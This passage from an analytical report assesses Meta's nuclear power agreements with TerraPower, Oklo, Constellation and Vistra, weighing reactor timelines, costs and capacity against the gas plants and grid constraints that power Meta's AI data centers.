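According to TerraPower (2026), its agreement with Meta has two parts. Meta will fund early development of two reactors with a combined capacity of 690 MW, which could deliver power as early as 2032. Early development generally means work such as choosing a site and preparing license applications, and it costs far less than building a plant. Meta also has rights to the energy from up to six more reactors, with a target of 2035. These six account for three quarters of the deal's 2.8 GW, but Meta has not committed to buy their energy, and TerraPower has not promised to build them all. The rights are still valuable if electricity is scarce in the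 2030s, because other buyers would presumably have to wait behind Meta.

TerraPower and Meta also give a larger figure of 4 GW, which includes 1.2 GW of storage. In a Natrium plant, the reactor runs steadily and heats molten salt, which is used to make steam. When demand is low, the operator stores some of the hot salt in tanks. When demand is high, the turbine uses this stored heat along with heat from the reactor and can produce 500 MW for more than five hours.

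Running at 500 MW for five hours supplies 775 MWh more than running at 345 MW. The plant has to store that energy first, for instance by running at about 304 MW for the other 19 hours of the day. The average is still 345 MW, or slightly less because the tanks lose some heat. Across eight plants, the extra 155 MW each comes to 1.24 GW, which is the 1.2 GW in the announcements. This power comes from energy the same reactors have already generated, so it doesn't add to their 2.8 GW of generation, and the 7.7 GW total for Meta's four deals excludes it.

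The storage still lets the owner sell more electricity in the evening, when prices are usually higher, and it may let the plant sell more capacity. But the steady 345 MW matters most for a data center that runs around the clock.

Neither company had publicly named a site for Meta's first two reactors by early December 2026. In January they had said they aimed to identify one "in the coming months". TerraPower has preliminary agreements to look for sites in Utah and Kansas, but these predate the Meta deal, and neither state is in PJM. Until TerraPower picks a location, no one can say which of Meta's data centers, if any, the plants could help.

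### Progress at Kemmerer, Wyoming

TerraPower is building its first Natrium plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming, with support from a Department of Energy program that selected the project in 2020. The Meta deal does not include power from this plant, but Meta's reactors would use the same design, so Kemmerer is the best test of whether TerraPower can deliver them.

TerraPower broke ground on the non-nuclear parts of the plant in June 2024. The NRC finished its safety review in December 2025 and issued a construction permit in early 2026, and TerraPower announced the official start of construction in April. The company will need a separate license to operate the reactor. The plant is expected to be finished in 2030, and TerraPower has secured all the components that take longest to make, according to World Nuclear News' *TerraPower selects more suppliers for Natrium components* (2026). In August the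 South Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility contracted to supply key equipment, according to World Nuclear News' *Doosan Enerbility contracted for Natrium components* (2026).

Then in September the engineering company Bechtel left the project. TerraPower had named it as design and construction partner as early as 2020. World Nuclear News' *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026) reports that the companies parted ways while considering the next phase, in which Bechtel would have taken on the full engineering, procurement and construction contract. Bechtel will still finish a facility for testing and loading sodium, but it told the state of Virginia that the change would affect around 200 positions there. TerraPower will seek new bids for the main contract and says construction "will maintain its current schedule".

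That may well be true for the next few months, since subcontractors are still at work and the main components are on order, but it is harder to believe for the whole four years. A new contractor will have to study plans that Bechtel helped to develop, agree on a price and assemble a team while the foundations are already going in. Neither company has explained the split in detail. The reason may have been a disagreement over who would pay for cost overruns, which is often the hardest thing to settle on a first-of-a-kind plant, but there is no public evidence for this.

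### Are the dates and costs credible?

Skeptics can point to earlier projects. The most recent reactors completed in the United States are two large water-cooled units at Vogtle in Georgia. They cost about $35 billion, up from a planned $14 billion, and started in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. Small reactors have not yet done better. NuScale, another US developer, planned a 462 MW plant in Idaho, but its estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion before the project collapsed in 2023. In November 2026, World Nuclear News reported that Canada's Ontario Power Generation was set to revise the timeline and cost of its first small reactor.

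The research firm BloombergNEF estimates that Oklo's 1.2 GW and TerraPower's first 690 MW will need more than $14 billion of investment (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deals Need $14 Billion in New Reactors, BloombergNEF Says*, 2026), or about $7.4 billion per gigawatt. At Vogtle's cost per gigawatt, the total would be nearly $30 billion. BloombergNEF's estimate could be right if reactors get cheaper as the companies build more of them, but it looks optimistic for the first few.

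Oklo's finances are a particular concern. Prior (2026) puts its cash reserves at $3.1 billion in November 2026, and Scott (2026) reports that analysts expect it to use about $6.3 billion between 2026 and 2030. Oklo would therefore need to find roughly another $3 billion even if nothing went wrong. It hasn't published a cost for Aurora-INL but has promised investors an update by the end of 2026.

Building many small reactors also does not necessarily save labor. Oklo expects to need about 35 permanent staff for each Aurora and another 40 to 50 for every eight reactors, or about 650 people for 1.2 GW. The Clinton plant employs about 600 for 1.1 GW. Oklo's best hope for lower costs is building the same reactor repeatedly, which it can begin only once the first one works.

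TerraPower has been more open about its price, at least in Britain. Twidale (2026), in *Gates-backed TerraPower targets British nuclear power plant start by 2034*, reported that the company expects to sell electricity there for less than £100 (roughly $130) per MWh. A typical existing US reactor costs about $30 per MWh to run. British costs may not carry over to the United States, but a buyer that only wanted cheap clean power would not choose a new Natrium reactor first.

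The developers argue that a committed customer changes the situation, and they are partly right. Enrichment companies wouldn't build HALEU plants without orders, and reactor developers couldn't promise to buy fuel for reactors that no one had ordered. Russia was the only commercial supplier when TerraPower planned Kemmerer, and losing that source after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine is the main reason the plant's target moved from 2028 to 2030. Centrus now has $5.4 billion in contracts and commitments for ordinary enriched uranium and HALEU. Oklo's order, which Meta's prepayment supports, is part of the reason Centrus can expand.

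Meta's agreements should help Oklo and TerraPower raise money, as Meta says. NuScale's project failed because too few of the small utilities involved would buy its power as the price rose. Meta is much richer than those utilities were and has more reason to pay extra for firm electricity. Lenders will still want binding purchase contracts, however, and not only rights to buy power.

A customer can do little to speed up the licensing and construction of a new design, however. TerraPower applied for Kemmerer's construction permit in March 2024, received it about two years later and expects construction to take about four more. At that pace, even an application filed in December 2026 would mean a finished plant around the end of 2032, and TerraPower can't file a full application without a site. The NRC should review a second Natrium faster than the first, so 2032 is possible, but 2034 or later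 seems more likely.

Oklo's dates are less credible. To open a first reactor in Ohio by 2030, Oklo would need its Idaho project to go well, new enrichment and fabrication plants to start on time, and approval from the NRC, which denied its last application. Each of these could happen, but it is unlikely that all of them will by 2030. Reaching the full 1.2 GW by 2034 would require almost everything to go right, and Oklo would then have to build reactors faster than any company has built this kind.

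## How much power the deals supply, and whether electricity limits AI computing

Meta's four agreements cover about as much capacity as seven reactors the size of the one at Clinton. They will add almost no new capacity before 2030, but Meta's largest data centers need power well before then.

### The combined total and timetable

Meta put the three deals it announced in January 2026 at up to 6.6 GW. Clinton brings the total to about 7.7 GW.

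| Deal | Already running | Uprates | Unbuilt reactors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation (Clinton) | 1,091 MW | 30 MW | None | 1,121 MW |
| Vistra | 2,176 MW | 433 MW | None | 2,609 MW |
| TerraPower | None | None | 2,760 MW | 2,760 MW |
| Oklo | None | None | 1,200 MW | 1,200 MW |
| Total | 3,267 MW | 463 MW | 3,960 MW | 7,690 MW |

The Clinton figures assume that the contract's 1,121 MW includes the uprate. Unbuilt reactors make up just over half of the total, and uprates 6%. Meta's announced funding is mainly for the first 840 MW of new reactors, about a fifth of the unbuilt capacity.

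The next table follows the companies' own target dates. Both capacity columns are running totals.

| End of year | What starts | Existing output Meta buys | New capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Perry | 1,268 MW | None |
| 2027 | Clinton and Davis-Besse | 3,267 MW | None |
| 2030 | First two Oklo reactors | 3,267 MW | 150 MW |
| 2031 | Perry uprate | 3,267 MW | About 260 MW |
| 2032 | Second Vistra uprate, first two TerraPower reactors | 3,267 MW | About 1,060 MW |
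| 2034 | Last Vistra uprate, rest of the Oklo campus | 3,267 MW | About 2,320 MW |
| 2035 | Six more TerraPower reactors | 3,267 MW | About 4,390 MW |

The table leaves out Clinton's 30 MW uprate, which has no public date, and any Oklo reactors that open between 2031 and 2033. It also treats Vistra's four uprates as equal in size. If the Oklo and TerraPower reactors are late, which seems likely, new capacity at the end of 2032 could be as little as 250 MW, from two Vistra uprates and Clinton's.

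### How many chips a gigawatt runs

Running an AI chip also takes power for memory, networking and cooling. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber et al., 2026) models servers with eight H100s each, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Each server draws up to 8.5 kW, or 1.06 kW per chip. Cooling, other overheads and a 5% safety margin raise this to about 1.31 kW, so a data center with 100,000 chips needs about 131 MW at peak. At that rate, 1 GW runs about 760,000 H100s.

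Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, draw more power. A rack of 72 uses roughly 120 kW. With the same overheads, that is about 2 kW per chip, so 1 GW runs just under 500,000 of them. Each Blackwell does several times as much computing as an H100, so a gigawatt supports more computing with fewer chips. The million GPUs Meta plans for Prometheus would need about 1.3 GW if they were all H100s and about 2 GW if they were all Blackwells.

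At 760,000 H100s per gigawatt, 7.7 GW could power almost 6 million H100s, but the deals don't make that much computing possible. The 3.3 GW from existing plants already serves other customers, nearly 4 GW more is unbuilt, and Meta still has to arrange a physical supply for each data center separately. The uprates are the only new capacity that doesn't depend on an unproven reactor. Their 463 MW would be enough for about 350,000 H100s, and Vistra doesn't expect to finish its share until 2034.

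### What powers Meta's data centers first

Prometheus already runs partly on gas. Meta's suppliers are building off-grid gas plants beside the data centers in New Albany. Farm and Dairy's *Ohio Power Siting Board approves fifth natural gas power plant* reports that two 200 MW plants, Socrates South and Socrates North, were under construction in June 2026, and that the board had just approved Socrates the Younger, a 250 MW plant with 116 MW of batteries. Socrates South was running by October, according to *Tell the Ohio Power Siting Board* (Becker, 2026), a campaigner's appeal against a fourth plant.

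Socrates South consists of 15 small turbines and 15 engines. Small turbines like these burn more fuel per megawatt-hour than a large modern plant, but a developer can probably get them sooner. Newkirk and colleagues cite waiting lists of four to seven years for new gas turbines, depending on the model.

The fourth plant, Neo, would add 500 MW, bringing the total to 1,150 MW, more than the 1 GW usually given for Prometheus. Neo still needed state approval in early December 2026. The Ground Rules, a local campaign site, lists 17 December as a tentative date for the siting board's decision. The timing may matter because Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, takes office on 11 January and campaigned on a conditional moratorium on data centers. She will appoint the officials who hold five of the board's seven votes (Thomas, 2026, *Ohio Regulators Just Approved a Data Center Gas Plant*).

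Hyperion, Meta's data center complex in northeastern Louisiana, is much larger. Meta plans for it to reach 5 GW and has raised the project's budget from $10 billion to $50 billion, according to *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Louisiana regulators approved three gas plants for the site in August 2025 (*Entergy to build gas plants for Meta's AI data center*, Gas Processing News, 2025). The local utility, Entergy, planned to open the first two in about 2028. The three plants will generate roughly 2.3 GW, according to *Meta to fund seven new natural gas power plants* (Tom's Hardware).

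In March 2026 Meta agreed to pay for seven more, with a combined capacity of over 5.2 GW, according to Entergy. The ten plants total 7.5 GW, nearly as much as all four nuclear agreements combined. Entergy says the construction will also serve "broader energy system needs", which may be why the capacity exceeds Hyperion's planned 5 GW. A site that depends on its own plants also needs spare capacity for when some are down for maintenance.

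*Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (Hawkins, 2026) reported on 19 November that Entergy was still preparing to seek approval for the seven additional plants, and that one of the plants it is already building had gone over its original budget. Who will bear the costs is in dispute. Entergy promises its other customers $2 billion in additional savings from the March agreement. IEEFA, a research institute that generally opposes new fossil fuel plants, argues in *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026) that customers will pay more.

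Across both states, Meta has about 3 GW of approved gas capacity and another 5.7 GW awaiting approval. The approved capacity alone is more than six times the size of the nuclear uprates, and some of it is already running.

Gas on this scale also makes it harder for Meta to match its electricity use with clean energy. Running around the clock at 5 GW, Hyperion would use about 44 TWh a year. The existing nuclear output under contract is about 26 TWh a year, and the uprates would add less than 4 TWh. Together, they would cover about two thirds of what Hyperion alone would use.

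### Other companies' nuclear contracts

Other large technology companies are also buying from existing nuclear plants and paying for uprates. World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026) describes a 20-year agreement between Google and Constellation for 890 MW of uprates at 11 reactors in PJM, and a 15-year agreement for 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing plants there. Uprates make up about a quarter of the combined capacity, twice their share of Meta's deals with Constellation and Vistra. Google's first uprate is due by 2028, three years before Perry's. Google has also backed the planned restart of the closed Duane Arnold plant in Iowa.

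Amazon's deals include a 190 MW expansion at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland and 1,200 MW from Vistra's Comanche Peak plant in Texas. The Texas contract is much more closely tied to computing than any of Meta's. According to World Nuclear News, Amazon will build a facility to use the power, which is expected to start arriving in 2027 and reach the full amount by 2032.

In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy the output, about 835 MW, of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that Constellation is restarting. Restarting a closed reactor adds more new electricity to the grid than a contract with a running plant does. Oracle has committed to take part of the output of Point Beach, an existing plant in Wisconsin, if state regulators approve.

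Some companies have taken a greater risk by contracting for power from fusion, which no one has yet used in a commercial power plant. *Nuclear fusion for AI* (Araiinejad and Nair, 2026) lists a Microsoft contract for 50 MW by 2028 and a Google contract for 200 MW. Meta's plans for new reactors are much larger, at up to 4 GW, but use fission, a proven technology.

### What it costs to wait for power

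The best argument that electricity limits AI is about speed to power, meaning how soon a data center can get electricity, as distinct from what the electricity costs. Newkirk and colleagues tried to put a price on the wait. They compared four ways to power a 100,000-chip training center at 4,317 locations across the continental United States:

- a grid connection
- an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup
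- off-grid solar panels and batteries that supply alternating current, as the grid does
- off-grid solar panels and batteries that supply direct current, which avoids the cost and losses of conversion

For each off-grid option, they found the cheapest design that could meet the center's full demand in at least 99% of hours. They then added the value of the computing lost while the chips have no power, using the H100's rental price of $2.40 per chip-hour. They divided the total cost by the energy delivered over the project's life, discounting both at 7% a year. They assumed that solar takes two years to build, gas about four, and a grid connection between two and a half and five, depending on the state.

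Grid power usually has the lowest energy cost. It costs about 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in Houston, compared with 27 cents for direct-current solar with batteries in West Texas. But when the value of computing lost while waiting for power is included, direct-current solar is cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%. If gas plants take only three years to come online, solar is cheapest in about 56% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

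By a rough calculation, waiting a year for power costs as much as paying 27 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 6 cents for about 11 years. At $2.40 an hour each, 100,000 chips rent for $2.1 billion a year. They use about 0.9 TWh of electricity in that time, which costs around $50 million at the lower price and $240 million at the higher one.

The study probably overstates the cost of delay. A chip's rental price has to cover the cost of buying it, and a company that knows its power will be late can order chips later or install them elsewhere. Still, the result doesn't depend on the full $2.40, because at the median location solar beats the grid whenever a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61.

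The grid waiting times are also uncertain, because Newkirk and colleagues took them from power plants waiting to connect, and the wait for data centers may differ. They assumed that developers can get land easily, but a solar farm for 131 MW of demand can need thousands of acres, and Hyperion's demand would be about 38 times as large.

Newkirk and colleagues see technology companies' contracts with aging and retired plants as a sign that the companies will pay to get power sooner. That may be true of Amazon at Comanche Peak, but Meta's nuclear contracts don't shorten the wait for a grid connection, and a reactor that opens in 2032 or later would compare very badly on speed. Meta must have other reasons for buying nuclear power, such as stable prices, clean energy claims and supply for the 2030s.

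### The shortage in PJM

US data centers used 76 TWh in 2018 and more than 200 TWh in 2025, when they accounted for 4.8% of the country's electricity, according to Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, expect the data centers of six large technology firms to use between 239 and 295 TWh worldwide in 2030, up from 118 TWh in 2024. That forecast could be too low, since Hyperion alone would account for at least a quarter of the increase if it were running at 5 GW by then. Chen, Zhou and colleagues also find that data centers could overload the grid in Oregon and Ireland, while Texas has much more room.

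PJM, one of the regions under strain, holds auctions for capacity in future years. The December 2025 auction, for the year starting in mid-2027, fell about 6.6 GW short of PJM's target even though the price reached its cap of roughly $333 per megawatt per day. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 40% of the auction's costs to data centers due to open in 2027 and 2028. Crosier and colleagues report that PJM raised its demand forecast by roughly 2 GW before the next auction, in July 2026, but that auction attracted only about 525 MW of new resources.

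Power companies have two reasons to build less than the region needs, even though high prices should encourage them to build. Crosier and colleagues point out that a new plant lowers the price its owner earns from all its other plants. The owner also can't be sure that the expected data centers will open. Even if a company decides to build, a turbine ordered today may take years to arrive.

The shortage is serious for PJM's customers, but the price of capacity is unlikely to stop an AI company. At the capped price, 1 GW of capacity costs about $122 million a year. That is less than 1% of the roughly $16 billion a year for which the 760,000 H100s that 1 GW can run would rent. Households and ordinary businesses would reduce their electricity use long before Meta did.

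A physical shortage of electricity would be harder for Meta to solve by spending more. Calvin Butler, chief executive of the utility Exelon, has warned of rolling blackouts as soon as 2027 in regions short of capacity. PJM or a local utility could also make new data centers wait for a connection or require them to switch off when supplies are tight.

### Can other supplies fill the gap?

Analysts at the research group Epoch AI, among others, argue that gas, solar, batteries and flexible demand can meet AI's electricity needs at a cost the industry can afford. The study by Newkirk and colleagues supports this view. They find that delay is expensive, but that a company could build its own off-grid supply in about two years and still be better off financially in most of the country.

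Developers are already bypassing the grid to power data centers. On 19 November 2026, the Ohio Power Siting Board approved two off-grid gas plants with a combined 2.15 GW. According to Thomas, that is about four times the new resources in PJM's latest auction, and the approvals raised Ohio's permitted total for such plants from 1.3 to 3.5 GW. Texas had recently approved about 5 GW. Google is pairing a Texas data center with more than 1 GW of wind, solar, storage and gas (Patel, 2026, *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center*).

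A permit doesn't guarantee that a plant will open on time, and local opposition is growing. One of the two Ohio plants will serve a data center in the village of Ashville. Sixteen days before the plant was approved, residents voted 1,469 to 331 against the developer's deal with the village. The plant still needs an air permit and a gas pipeline.

A data center on the grid is much easier to connect if it can cut its use during the few hours a year when the grid is under the most pressure. Araiinejad and Nair cite trials in which Google reduced the load of conventional data centers by 10 to 20% without harming service, but they consider AI training much less flexible because interrupting it is costly. Newkirk and colleagues' figures suggest that short interruptions are affordable. For their solar designs, 99% availability is worth paying for almost everywhere, but the extra computing from 99.9%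 availability is never worth the cost of the extra equipment. An operator could sensibly accept about 88 hours a year without full power.

In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked powered buildings, which is direct evidence that electricity was the tighter limit for Microsoft. But memory chips, which every AI processor needs, also ran short in 2026, and a company that can't get enough of them gains little from having power a year earlier.

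For the next few years, electricity will probably delay some data centers and determine where companies build others. It is less likely to cap total AI computing, because companies can afford to pay several times the normal price for power and have found ways to get it without waiting for the grid. This could change if turbine makers can't keep up with demand or more states restrict on-site gas. Meta's nuclear deals will make little difference in that period, since nearly all the new capacity they support is due after 2030.
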